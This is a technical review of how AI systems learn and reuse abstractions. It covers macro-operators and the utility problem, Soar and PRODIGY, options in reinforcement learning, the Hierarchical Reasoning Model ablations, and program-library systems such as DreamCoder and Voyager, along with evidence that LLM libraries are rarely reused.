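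C & D & E & F → J

Soar also replaces some specific objects with variables, so that a rule it formed with one block can apply to another. The chunk is an abstraction in the ordinary sense, because it keeps the facts the result depended on and ignores the rest. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) showed that Soar could acquire macro-operators by the same mechanism.

### When more macros make search slower

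A program without a complete table of macros has to try its macros alongside the ordinary moves, so each stored macro adds an option at every step. Suppose a puzzle allows 4 moves at each step and the solution takes 12 moves. The table below shows how many possible sequences a blind search has with different sets of macros. In the middle three rows, the solution consists of four consecutive three-move macros.

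| Macros stored | Options per step | Steps to the solution | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 12 | 4¹², about 16.8 million |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 10⁴, or 10,000 |
| 60 | 64 | 4 | 64⁴, about 16.8 million |
| 300 | 304 | 4 | 304⁴, about 8.5 billion |
| 6 that don't fit the solution | 10 | 12 | 10¹², or a trillion |

Six well-chosen macros cut the search by a factor of more than 1,600. With 60 macros, the search is exactly as large as with none, because choosing once among 64 options (60 macros and 4 single moves) takes as much work as choosing three times among 4. With 300, it is about 500 times as large as with none. Most of those 300 would have to be of other lengths, since there are only 64 different three-move sequences.

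In general, if there are b moves and the useful macros are L moves long, storing m macros shrinks the search only if b + m < b^L, whatever the length of the solution. With six-move macros, the limit on m in this puzzle rises from 60 to 4,092, but a longer sequence is less likely to fit the next problem. If none fits, six macros make the search about 60,000 times larger, as the last row of the table shows.

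In *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle*, Finkelstein and Markovitch say that the main difficulty with learning macros is the vast number a program could acquire. Researchers call the general difficulty the *utility problem*, meaning that stored knowledge can add more work than it saves.

Steven Minton's 1988 book *Learning Search Control Knowledge* made this measurable. His program, PRODIGY, learned rules for choosing among moves, including rules for rejecting them. Minton defined a rule's utility as the average search effort it saves minus the effort of using it (Zito-Wolf, *Book Review*, 1991). Some of that effort is spent even when the rule turns out not to apply, so *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) compares the total benefit of applying a rule with the total effort of testing it. Suppose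 a rule saves 100 milliseconds whenever it applies, but it applies only once in 50 tests, and each test takes 3 milliseconds. The program then spends 150 milliseconds on testing to save 100, so the rule slows it down even though the rule is correct.

PRODIGY monitored its new rules in use and discarded those that took more time than they saved, keeping about 20%. With these it solved problems two to three times faster in three test domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. The speedup was close to that from hand-written rules, and greater than that from learned macros in two of the three domains. Most of the useful rules came from failed choices or from goals that interfered with each other, and few came from successes.

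Zito-Wolf was impressed but had some reservations. A rule that narrows the choice at every step should help more as problems grow, but Minton's data did not clearly show this. Minton had also arranged the training problems from easy to hard, because the simplest examples yielded the best rules, and a learner in the real world can't count on getting its problems in that order.

### Chunks that are expensive one at a time

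Even a small set of rules can slow Soar down, because a single rule can take a long time to match. Tambe and colleagues measured eight tasks before and after chunking. In every task, Soar needed far fewer actions afterwards, but in four of them it spent at least as much time as before on matching rules to the situation. The worst was a magic-square puzzle, where chunking cut the number of actions by a factor of 6.6 but made each action take about 25 times as long, so matching took four times as long overall. In the other four tasks, matching became five to ten times faster. The four tasks that didn't speed up were the only such cases among several dozen in Soar's history.

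A simple grid shows how a chunk can slow Soar down by moving the search from solving the problem to checking whether the chunk applies. Every point on the grid has four neighbours, and Soar has to travel between two points that are four steps apart. Having done so once, it forms a chunk whose condition is roughly that a four-step path leads from the current point to the goal, and whose action is to prefer the first step of that path. To test the condition, Soar follows every path of up to four steps, which makes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches. Solving the problem without the chunk took only four partial matches per step.

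To remedy this, Tambe and colleagues restricted how Soar could describe the grid. They labelled each point's neighbours as up, down, left and right, so that a chunk specified one particular route, such as up, right, up, right, and took four partial matches to test. The new chunk was less general, and covering all the cases of the old one would take 25 such chunks, but these would need only 100 partial matches in total. For paths of eight steps, the restricted chunks would need 648 partial matches in total, compared with 87,380 for the old chunk.

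The same restriction helped on real runs. Chunking lengthened the Eight Puzzle run from 28.7 seconds to 34.6 with the original descriptions, but shortened it from 26.7 seconds to 8.9 with the restricted ones, although Soar then needed 86 chunks instead of 11. The larger set of narrow chunks therefore worked better than the smaller set of general ones, which is a problem for ranking abstractions by how much they cover.

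Most other remedies involve selection or forgetting. Minton's MORRIS program, described in *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving* (1985), saved a plan fragment only if it came up often or helped with a difficult subproblem. Iba's MACLEARN filtered proposed macros before storing them and later deleted those that had never appeared in a solution. Tambe and colleagues rejected this approach for Soar, partly because Soar could not inspect its own stored rules and partly because they wanted a guarantee that learning would never slow the program down. Their restriction limits the computation each chunk requires but does not guarantee any benefit. Even a chunk that requires little computation can do harm, because a stored solution may prevent a program from finding a better one, as Tambe and Rosenbloom point out in *On the Masking Effect*.

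These results count against any version of the thesis that values abstractions only for being compact and reusable. Every solved problem supplied candidates, so producing them was easy. Deciding which to keep was harder, and it determined whether learning made a program much faster or slower than it would have been without learning. Choosing abstractions therefore matters as much as making them. A defender can fairly reply that choosing is part of abstraction, which means keeping what matters for a purpose. But this changes the thesis, because what is worth keeping depends on future problems and on how much work it takes to look things up, and neither can be determined from the description alone. Designers of options in reinforcement learning and of program libraries also have to choose which abstractions to keep.

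### How people simplify a problem before planning

People also have to decide what to include when they think about a problem, and they seem to do it afresh each time. In *People Construct Simplified Mental Representations to Plan* (2022), Mark Ho and colleagues asked people to steer through on-screen mazes in which only some of the obstacles affected the best route. They then asked participants how aware they had been of each obstacle, and in some experiments they also tested memory.

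Their theory has the same form as Minton's definition of utility. People plan with whichever set of obstacles gives the highest value of

(quality of the resulting plan) − (cost of keeping those obstacles in mind)

The theory helped predict which obstacles people noticed and remembered, even after the researchers allowed for simpler explanations such as how close an obstacle was to the route. But it does not explain how people find the right set of obstacles to consider. Ten obstacles can form 1,024 different sets, and evaluating every set would take far more work than planning with all ten obstacles in mind.

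In *Humans Decompose Tasks by Trading Off Utility and Computational Cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) studied how 806 people chose intermediate goals on 30 networks of connected places. The choices fitted the theory that people divide a task to reduce the work of planning while still performing well. The best fit came from a simple rule of thumb of choosing a place that lies on many of the shortest routes between other places, such as the bridge for the hiker in the forest. In both experiments, though, the researchers supplied the obstacles and the places, so the participants only had to choose among existing units.

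## Hierarchical learning: options and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A macro-operator works on a Rubik's Cube because a twist always has the same effect. A robot whose wheels sometimes slip can't cross a room by following a fixed list of moves, because after one slip it carries out the rest from the wrong place. It needs a unit of behaviour that responds to what happens along the way, which reinforcement learning researchers call an *option*.

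In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action, and the surroundings return a new state and a number, the reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Delayed rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes a step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. The *value* V(s) of a state s is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

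V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r is the expected immediate reward, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. An agent that knows r and P can plan by guessing a value for every state and then applying the equation to all of them in repeated rounds. But each round extends a reward's effect on these values only one step further back. If the only reward is fifty steps away, the agent needs fifty rounds before the reward affects its choice.

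### What an option consists of

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, looked for the smallest extension of this scheme that would allow for behaviour on longer time scales. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a Markov chain whose probabilities depend on the agent's actions.) They defined an option by three things:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the option may start
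- a policy π, which chooses the actions while the option runs
- a termination condition β, where β(s) is the probability that the option stops on reaching state s.

An option for opening a door, for example, can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. A single action is an option that always lasts one step, and a macro is an option that follows a fixed sequence of actions. Options can be composed by running one after another, which makes a new option, and they can form a hierarchy because an option can call other options.

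To plan with an option, the agent needs to predict where it will stop and how much reward it will collect on the way, but not the route. Sutton, Precup and Singh put the delay into the prediction itself:

p(s′ | s, o) = Σ γᵏ × (probability that option o, started in s, stops in s′ after k steps)

where the sum runs over k. The Bellman equation then becomes

V(s) = max over options o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ]

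where r(s, o) is the discounted reward that the option collects while it runs. Since the equation has the same form as before, the usual planning methods still work.

If the agent's predictions about its options are correct, its plan will earn the value it calculated, although a plan made of single actions might earn more. Planning with grouped states generally lacks this guarantee because the grouping may not be lumpable. An option's model avoids this problem because it still starts from an exact state.

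### Four rooms

Sutton, Precup and Singh illustrated this with a grid of four rooms joined by four doorways. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right, but a third of the time it goes in one of the other directions. Each room has two options, one for walking to each of its doorways. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and γ is 0.9.

Suppose the goal is in a doorway and moves never go wrong. A cell four steps from the goal is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.656. With single actions, each round of planning extends the correct values one step further from the goal, so this cell gets its value in the fourth round. With the doorway option, it gets its value in the first round, because the option's model already includes all four steps.

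A cell in the next room is five steps from a doorway that is six steps from the goal. In the first round, the doorway gets the value 0.9⁶ = 0.531. In the second, the cell gets 0.9⁵ × 0.531 = 0.314.

| Place | Value | Rounds with single actions | Rounds with doorway options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 steps from the goal | 0.656 | 4 | 1 |
| Doorway 6 steps from the goal | 0.531 | 6 | 1 |
| Cell 5 steps beyond that doorway | 0.314 | 11 | 2 |

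In the actual simulation, which included slips, two rounds with doorway options were enough to estimate every cell's value accurately. Each round also took less computation, because the agent compared only two options in each cell instead of four actions.

When the goal is in the middle of a room, the doorway options can't take an agent straight to it, because they stop only at doorways. An agent that planned with both options and single actions spread values one cell at a time for the first two rounds. By then a doorway had a value, and the options spread values quickly from there through the other rooms. Doorway options also helped agents that learned by trial and error, without models, reach either goal much sooner, even on the first attempt. But when the goal was in mid-room, agents with only doorway options did worst in the long run. Their options left out stopping inside a room, which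 this task required, so they could only run between doorways until they happened to cross the goal.

One remedy is to let the agent interrupt an option. At each step it compares the value of continuing the option with the value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again is better. Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that this never makes the agent's behaviour worse, provided its values are correct. They left aside the utility problem familiar from macros, though they noted that using options indiscriminately can slow planning.

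### How an agent can find its own options

The researchers gave the four-rooms agent its options, so it didn't have to discover that doorways matter. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways for agents to find options themselves. Many of these look for bottlenecks, states an agent must pass through to get from one region to another. Şimşek and Barto, for example, mapped which states lead to which and picked out those on many of the shortest paths between other states. If two rooms of 20 cells share one doorway, the 40 cells form 780 pairs, and in 400 of these the shortest path runs through the doorway. Much the same rule best fitted people's choices of intermediate goals in the study by Correa, Ho and colleagues. Once the agent has found a bottleneck, it learns a policy for a new option by rewarding itself for getting there.

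*Spectral* methods use the same map but turn it into a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Each eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number e(s) to every state, and in the most useful ones, neighbouring states have similar numbers. With two rooms and a doorway, one eigenvector is low in one room and high in the other. An *eigenoption* rewards the agent for increasing the number:

r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

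Following this reward takes the agent from one room to the other. Eigenvectors that vary over shorter distances produce options for shorter trips. Neural networks can approximate the eigenvectors without listing every state. Researchers have used this approach to find options in Atari games.

Both methods usually look only at the layout and ignore the rewards. This makes their options reusable when the goal moves, but it can also make them useless. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) tested options in two rooms where the direct route to the doorway crosses an area in which the agent loses 1 point per step, so the best route goes around it. An option for taking the shortest path to the doorway made planning slower than having no option, while an option that also counted the penalties along the way made planning much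 faster. The shortest-path option is compact to describe and easy to reuse, but it was rarely part of a good plan here.

Their solution also suggests which options to learn. Suppose the agent estimates the value of a state by adding up features xᵢ(s), each multiplied by a weight wᵢ. For each feature whose weight sometimes changes, the agent sets itself the task of collecting ordinary reward and then stopping in a state with a high estimated value, plus a bonus:

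bonus = (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ) xᵢ(s)

where w̄ᵢ is one of the highest weights the feature has had. A hiker who has just had a drink, for example, places little weight on water now, but can still learn a good way to the spring because water will matter again later. If a feature's weight never changes, there is no need for a separate option, since the agent can learn its value once and for all.

Klissarov and colleagues warn that finding a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the problem without one. An option, like a stored fragment of code, is worth learning only if the agent uses it often enough.

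### OaK: making new options indefinitely

Richard Sutton has since proposed a design for an agent that never stops making options. He calls it OaK, for "options and knowledge". According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), which outlines his talk, the agent continually repeats five steps:

1. It constructs a new feature of its situation.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of attaining that feature.
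3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem.
4. It learns a model of what the option does.
5. It plans with the model.

A robot might construct a feature for standing in a doorway, practise reaching doorways, learn how long this takes from different places, and then plan its deliveries from doorway to doorway. Every part of the agent keeps learning, and the agent adjusts a separate learning rate for each weight.

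Sutton's reason for this design closely resembles the first three steps of the argument for abstraction. In a 2026 lecture at MIT, he said that the world is too big for an agent to represent in full, and that learning alone isn't enough: "You have to be able to get more complex" (The Tech, 2026). Designers can't supply all the abstractions in advance, so the agent has to create them while it runs.

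OaK's first step is its most ambitious. The 2022 method started from existing features, supplied by an expert or learned by a neural network, and an agent with poor features would set itself poor subproblems. OaK is still a research programme. In July 2026, Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen to found Oak Lab, which hopes to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts (roughly the power of a human brain), as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

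### Options inside a network that predicts actions

A network may also form something like options without being explicitly trained to. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings of agents to predict each agent's next action, much as a language model predicts the next word. The agents, which either moved on a grid or controlled a simulated four-legged robot, visited coloured locations in a particular order. The recordings contained observations and actions, but no rewards or information about where the agent was heading.

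The grid network had learned to infer where an agent was heading, which helps predict its next step. A linear classifier could read the agent's current subgoal from the network's internal activity, more and more reliably as the agent moved. The researchers could also steer both networks towards a subgoal by making a small linear change to the activity in their middle layers. By applying these changes in the right order, they got the networks to complete subgoals in new orders and in longer sequences than any in training.

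So far the researchers had used the true subgoals as labels. They then trained a second network, the *metacontroller*, to find the units without labels. It steers the first network with a code z, which it updates at each step t according to

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

where z̃ₜ is a proposed new code and βₜ is a switch between 0 and 1. Near 0, the old code stays in place, and near 1, the new one replaces it. During training, the metacontroller could see the whole recording, including the future, but it had to trade accurate prediction against the amount of information that it passed on. This resembles minimising description length, with the plan in place of the hypothesis. The switch came to stay near 0 for long stretches and to jump to 1 almost exactly when the subgoal changed. Each code therefore behaved like an option with a learned termination condition.

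These units made a large difference on new tasks that gave a reward only after the whole sequence. Choosing single actions at random from the trained network succeeded about once in a million attempts, so standard reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from and failed. An agent that learned to choose codes instead succeeded most of the time, largely because it had far fewer possibilities to try. With six possible subgoals and four to visit, for example, there are at most 1,296 sequences, however many steps each subgoal takes.

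Two variants help show where the benefit comes from. A metacontroller that had to pick a new code at every step also started with a high success rate, but the agent then failed to improve, because it had to work out which of far more choices had led to each reward. When the researchers trained both networks together from scratch, the metacontroller usually switched codes once at the beginning and never again, and the agent's success rate stayed near zero. Good units emerged only when the researchers first trained the first network to predict actions and then left it unchanged.

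This is good evidence that compression can find reusable units, and that reusing them can solve problems that step-by-step search can't. The evidence is limited because Kobayashi and colleagues built the tasks out of subgoals, so there was a clean division to find. They urge caution because the setting was so controlled, and they suggest testing the method on the reasoning of language models.

The result also makes it harder to say what counts as a hierarchy. Klissarov and colleagues cite it as an example of a single network containing options that its designers never built as a separate part. They argue that hierarchy depends on how an agent defines and learns its behaviour, whatever its architecture. If they are right, removing a visible level from a system doesn't necessarily remove the hierarchy.

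### Does the hierarchy help, or the exploration?

Six years earlier, *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) investigated why hierarchical agents did better. In its four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze or push blocks. Ordinary agents made almost no progress, while hierarchical agents often succeeded. In the best hierarchical agent, a high-level policy chose a destination every ten steps, and a low-level policy moved the joints to get there.

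The two levels could have helped by making it easier to learn from a given set of experiences or by leading the agent to more useful ones. To separate these effects, the researchers trained an ordinary "shadow" agent on a mixture of its own experience (70%) and that of a hierarchical agent (30%). The shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchical one on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, as long as it added up rewards over a few steps before each update. An agent without levels therefore needed little more than good experience to nearly match the hierarchical one.

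They then looked for simpler ways to collect good experience. Explore & Exploit alternates at random between a policy trained to maximize reward and another trained to reach random places. Switching Ensemble switches at random among five policies trained to maximize reward. Neither method has a high-level policy, yet each matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. Keeping the same policy for several steps usually worked better than switching at every step.

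Nachum and colleagues concluded that hierarchy helped mainly by improving exploration. This is convincing for their tasks, but it is weaker evidence against abstraction than against hierarchy. The experiment removed the high-level policy that decides where to go next, but Explore & Exploit still uses places as goals instead of joint movements, and it follows each policy for several steps. The researchers also chose to describe places by their horizontal coordinates, which is a very good abstraction for a walking robot. Separate networks for the different policies worked consistently better than a shared one, so dividing the work did matter.

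### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with two levels, and claimed remarkable results for it. According to *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), the design is inspired by the brain's different processing speeds. A high-level module handles "slow, abstract planning" and a low-level module handles fast, detailed computation. HRM has only 27 million parameters, and its developers trained it on about 1,000 examples.

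Each module has its own internal state, z_H for the high level and z_L for the low level. Given a puzzle x, the modules take turns:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), repeated several times

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

After a few such cycles, the model produces a complete answer and a score that determines whether to stop. If it continues, it runs the whole process again to improve the answer. This *outer loop* is separate from the two levels, and the paper said much less about it.

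HRM's claimed score was 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran the model on hidden puzzles and took it apart. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, from August 2025, gives a verified score of 32%, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It calls 32% impressive for such a small model and puts the drop from 41% at the high end of normal variation. The experiments on the model's parts used the public puzzles:

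| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM, and equal with a single pass |
| Use more or fewer high-level and low-level steps | Lower score |
| Allow one refinement of the answer instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train with up to 16 passes, but answer after one | Over 15 points higher than training with one |
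| Leave out 560 other training puzzles | 31% instead of 41% |

A transformer is the standard network behind language models. The researchers hadn't tuned theirs for the task, and it used less computation than HRM, so even the remaining five points may not be due to HRM's two levels. Refining the answer contributed far more. It helped mostly during training, since a network trained with refinement did much better even when it had to answer in one pass.

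When HRM answers one of these puzzles, it sees only the new grid and the puzzle's identification number, not the example pairs. It has to store the rule for each number in its weights during training, using the example pairs but never the test answers. It therefore can't attempt a puzzle whose number was absent from training.

ARC Prize concludes that most of the performance comes from memorising solutions to the particular puzzles in the test, and that learning from other puzzles has limited benefits. The evidence for this is less clear than for the finding about the two levels. The score fell by about a quarter, from 41% to 31%, when only 400 puzzles remained in training, and training on one of those could still help with the others. The researchers had no time to train on each puzzle separately, but guessed that HRM would then score about 21%, like a similar system trained that way. If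 they are right, about half of HRM's score depends on learning from other puzzles.

### A smaller model with one network

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. HRM's comparable ARC-AGI-1 score is 40.3%, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026).

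TRM keeps a current answer y and a set of working notes z. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this up to 16 times. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, suggests that this lets the model correct earlier errors with very few parameters and little overfitting. The paper that introduced TRM won the competition's first prize for research papers.

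TRM has no separate planner and worker, but it still has a fast inner loop inside a slower outer one. Its success shows that the two loops don't need different networks, but not that they could run at the same speed or that one loop would be enough. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) sums up the later analyses by saying that HRM's gains "may largely stem from recurrence rather than explicit hierarchy". Recurrence here means applying the same computation repeatedly.

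### Two levels are not the same as reusable skills

HRM's hierarchy consists of two levels of computation that run at different speeds during one attempt at a puzzle. Neither level is a skill that the model can store and reuse on another problem, as an agent can with an option. The ablations are strong evidence that building two levels into a network does not by itself produce useful abstraction, but they provide little evidence about options.

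Nachum and colleagues also did not test reuse. They compared agents on single tasks and acknowledge that they did not evaluate transfer between tasks, a possible benefit of hierarchy. Yet options should help most when they are reused on new problems, because an agent that solves only one problem has little chance to make up for the effort of finding them.

There is some evidence that options help with new tasks. Klissarov and colleagues report that options based on the graph Laplacian were useful in simple worlds where the goal kept moving, and in more complex ones where the layout changed too. In the experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, agents reused units in longer and unfamiliar sequences. But the new tasks still involved the same kinds of world and subgoal. A harder test would be to move a hierarchical agent to a world with different subgoals and compare it with a non-hierarchical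 agent that had the same total experience, including the experience the hierarchical agent used to find its options.

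## Libraries of reusable programs: DreamCoder and the skill files of language-model agents

Programs are another way to store a skill. A programmer can write a function once and call it by name from any later program, and functions can call other functions, so a library can grow in layers. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that builds such a library itself. The system starts with a small programming language and a set of tasks, each with a few examples of what a program should do. For instance, if one example pairs "Alan Turing" with "A.T.", the program should also turn "Grace Hopper" into "G.H."

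### How DreamCoder learns

DreamCoder repeats a cycle of three phases, which its designers named after waking and two kinds of sleep:

1. *Waking.* It searches for programs that solve the tasks. It tries the most probable candidates first, checks each against the examples, and keeps up to five solutions per task.
2. *Abstraction.* It finds code that its solutions have in common, turns this code into new functions and adds them to the library.
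3. *Dreaming.* It trains a neural network to look at a task and predict which functions the solution will need. The network then guides the search in the next waking phase.

In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder looks for the library L that minimises

−log P(L) + Σ min [ −log P(x | ρ) − log P(ρ | L) ]

where the sum runs over the tasks x, and the minimum over the different ways ρ of rewriting the program that solved x. With logarithms to base 2, the first term is the number of bits needed to state the library, and the last is the number needed to write the program using that library. The middle term measures how well the program fits the task, and is zero if it reproduces every example. As with the 50-bit fragment of code, a new function must save more bits than it costs.

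Shared code can be hard to spot. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. In a language without loops, both programs change the first number and then repeat the procedure on the rest of the list until nothing is left. They differ only in the change they make. Turning that change into a parameter gives a function called *map*, which applies any operation to every item. But *map* doesn't appear as identical text in the original programs, so DreamCoder has to rewrite them until the shared part appears. In this example, they can be rewritten in about 10¹⁴ ways. Ellis and colleagues found a data structure that represents all of these rewrites with about a million nodes, so the computer can search them in minutes instead of centuries.

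The dreaming phase supplies extra training data, since 100 to 200 tasks are too few to train a large network. DreamCoder combines library functions at random into new programs, uses these programs to invent tasks, and then solves the tasks. The network trains on an equal mix of invented and real tasks. When the tasks are drawings, the early invented ones are mostly simple line segments, but they become more elaborate as the library grows.

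### From filtering to sorting

When DreamCoder worked on lists of numbers, it learned to sort them by way of three simpler functions. The list 3, 8, 5 shows how each can build on the one before:

- *Filter* keeps the items that pass a test. Filtering for numbers above 4 gives 8, 5.
- *Maximum* filters for a number that has nothing greater than it in the list, which gives 8.
- *Nth largest* can use both. To get the second largest, it filters for numbers that have at least one greater number, which gives 3, 5, and then takes the maximum, 5.
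- *Sort* asks for the largest number, the second largest and so on, which gives 8, 5, 3.

DreamCoder found its sorting program in the sixth cycle, after less than ten minutes of search. The program makes five function calls. Written without the learned functions, the same program needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

A library, like a set of macros, shortens the solution but adds options at every step. Suppose a language starts with 20 functions and learning adds another 20, which shorten a solution from 32 calls to five. A blind search for that solution has about 4 × 10⁴¹ sequences to try in the original language and about 100 million in the larger one. The network then narrows the choice at each step, and if it can narrow it to ten functions, only 100,000 sequences remain.

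### What the library added

Ellis and colleagues tried DreamCoder in eight domains, including these:

| Domain | Some of the functions it learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text editing | Text operations that work across tasks | 79.6% of 108 new tasks solved, up from 3.7% before learning |
| Drawing with a pen | Polygons, spirals, radial symmetry | Nearly all new tasks solved |
| Building block towers | Arches, staircases, bridges | Nearly all new tasks solved |
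| Formulas from physics | Vector operations, an inverse-square pattern | 93% of 60 formulas found |
| Basic list programming | *Map* and other standard operations on lists | All 20 tasks solved |

DreamCoder solved nearly as many text-editing problems as the winner of a 2017 competition, which solved 82.4%, and slightly more when given the same computing time. The competitors could use functions that people had written for each problem, while DreamCoder used one library for all of them.

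The improvement from 3.7% to 79.6% combines the effects of the library and the network. To separate them, the researchers removed each in turn, and the full system solved the most new tasks in every domain they compared. In drawing and tower building, no reduced version or rival method solved more than 60%. The researchers also tested a version whose library grew by storing whole solutions as new functions, without looking for common parts. It solved fewer tasks than DreamCoder, so compression contributed something that storage alone did not. Libraries with more layers were also associated with better results (a correlation of 0.79), but this is weaker evidence because the number of layers and the results both tend to increase during training.

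For the physics formulas, DreamCoder started with arithmetic and a few list functions, and saw only numerical examples. It formed a general inverse-square function and used it to express both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law. Krakauer and colleagues chose the same link between the two laws to illustrate emergent intelligence. But people gave DreamCoder a lot of help by picking the 60 formulas from exam crib sheets and generating clean numbers from them. It also builds a separate library for each domain, so it can reuse its abstractions on new problems of a familiar kind but can't carry an idea from physics over to tower building.

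DreamCoder is also slow when it starts with very few functions. The 20 list-programming tasks took about a year of processor time, and Ellis and colleagues concluded that AI systems should start with a richer set of functions.

Two successors worked on different parts of the cycle. Stitch, the system in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022), speeds up abstraction by searching for useful functions from the top down, without listing every possibility. *LILO* (2023) uses a language model to propose solutions alongside the ordinary search, and documents the functions it extracts. But *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) reports that Li and Ellis later got much better results than LILO's without a library, by training a language model on the domain and sampling many programs from it.

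### Voyager's library in Minecraft

Language models made it possible to build libraries in ordinary programming languages. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. GPT-4 proposes a task, writes a program to carry it out, and revises the program for up to four rounds using error messages and feedback from the game. If a second copy of GPT-4 judges that the task is complete, Voyager stores the program with a description. For each new task, Voyager retrieves the five programs whose descriptions match best and adds them to GPT-4's prompt.

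DreamCoder looks for common parts in its solutions, while Voyager stores each successful program whole, though Voyager prompts GPT-4 to write functions general enough to reuse.

Wang and colleagues tested the library on four unfamiliar tasks in a new world, starting with no materials. The table shows how many rounds of prompting Voyager needed on average over three attempts:

| Task | With the library | Without it |
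|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (two of three attempts succeeded) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

AutoGPT, a different agent, failed every time on its own but succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts with Voyager's library, so the stored programs must have contained knowledge useful outside Voyager.

For Voyager itself, the library mainly saved time, since Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without it. During free exploration, Voyager found new items more slowly in the later stages without the library. Changes to other parts of the system greatly reduced the number of items found, by 93% when tasks came in random order and by 73% when Voyager did not check whether a task was complete.

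These comparisons also leave out the rounds needed to build the library. It saved about 43 rounds over the four tasks, or 11 per task. If building it took 160 rounds of exploration, the length of the main runs, Voyager would have to use it on about fifteen such tasks to save as many rounds as it took to build. The library may be worth building for an agent that keeps playing, but it isn't for one with only four tasks.

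### Libraries that nobody used

None of Voyager's comparisons measures how often the agent called its stored programs. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) counts these calls for two systems that build libraries for mathematics. Both systems had higher reported scores than systems without a library.

One of these, LEGO-Prover, turns proofs in ordinary language into formal proofs that a computer can check. One part writes the proofs, while another proves small results called lemmas and adapts them for later use. The other system, TroVE, answers mathematics questions by writing Python programs. It writes fifteen for each question. Five ignore the library, five add a new function to it and five use a stored one. TroVE then chooses the answer by majority vote.

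| | LEGO-Prover | TroVE |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the library | Over 20,000 lemmas | 15 functions |
| Problems | 495 successful proofs | 3,201 questions |
| Items reused in a correct solution | 1 | 2 |
| Total reuses | 1 | 3 |

About 6% of LEGO-Prover's lemmas appeared in the prompts that led to successful proofs, but only one appeared word for word in two proofs. The researchers also searched for the lemmas by name, in case the model had altered the text, and found six that it had reused once and none that it had reused more often. TroVE's two reused functions, which test whether a number is prime and whether it is a perfect square, are easy for a language model to write from scratch.

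They then tested the systems without reuse. On a sample of 12 problems, LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer when it couldn't share lemmas between problems. TroVE did better without its library in three of the four subjects they tried. The LEGO-Prover sample is too small to settle much, but together with the counts, these results make it unlikely that reuse caused the higher scores.

LEGO-Prover's developers had already offered a possible defence: many lemmas that can't be reused directly are still "very helpful as reference examples", much as a mathematician might adapt an old argument without citing it. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested this by measuring what fraction of a lemma's words would have to change for it to appear in a proof. The lemmas in the model's prompt resembled its proofs more closely than other lemmas did, so the model was using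 them. But they were no more likely than other lemmas to resemble at least two proofs, so each lemma seemed to help with only one problem.

LEGO-Prover's higher scores came mostly from extra computation. Using GPT-4o and the same number of attempts, it solved 29.3% of a sample of problems, compared with 23.1% for a simpler system without a library. But each of its attempts used about six times as much computation, and when both systems were given the same amount, its score fell to 23.8%. With the smaller GPT-4o mini and equal computation, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5% and the simpler system solved 35.9%.

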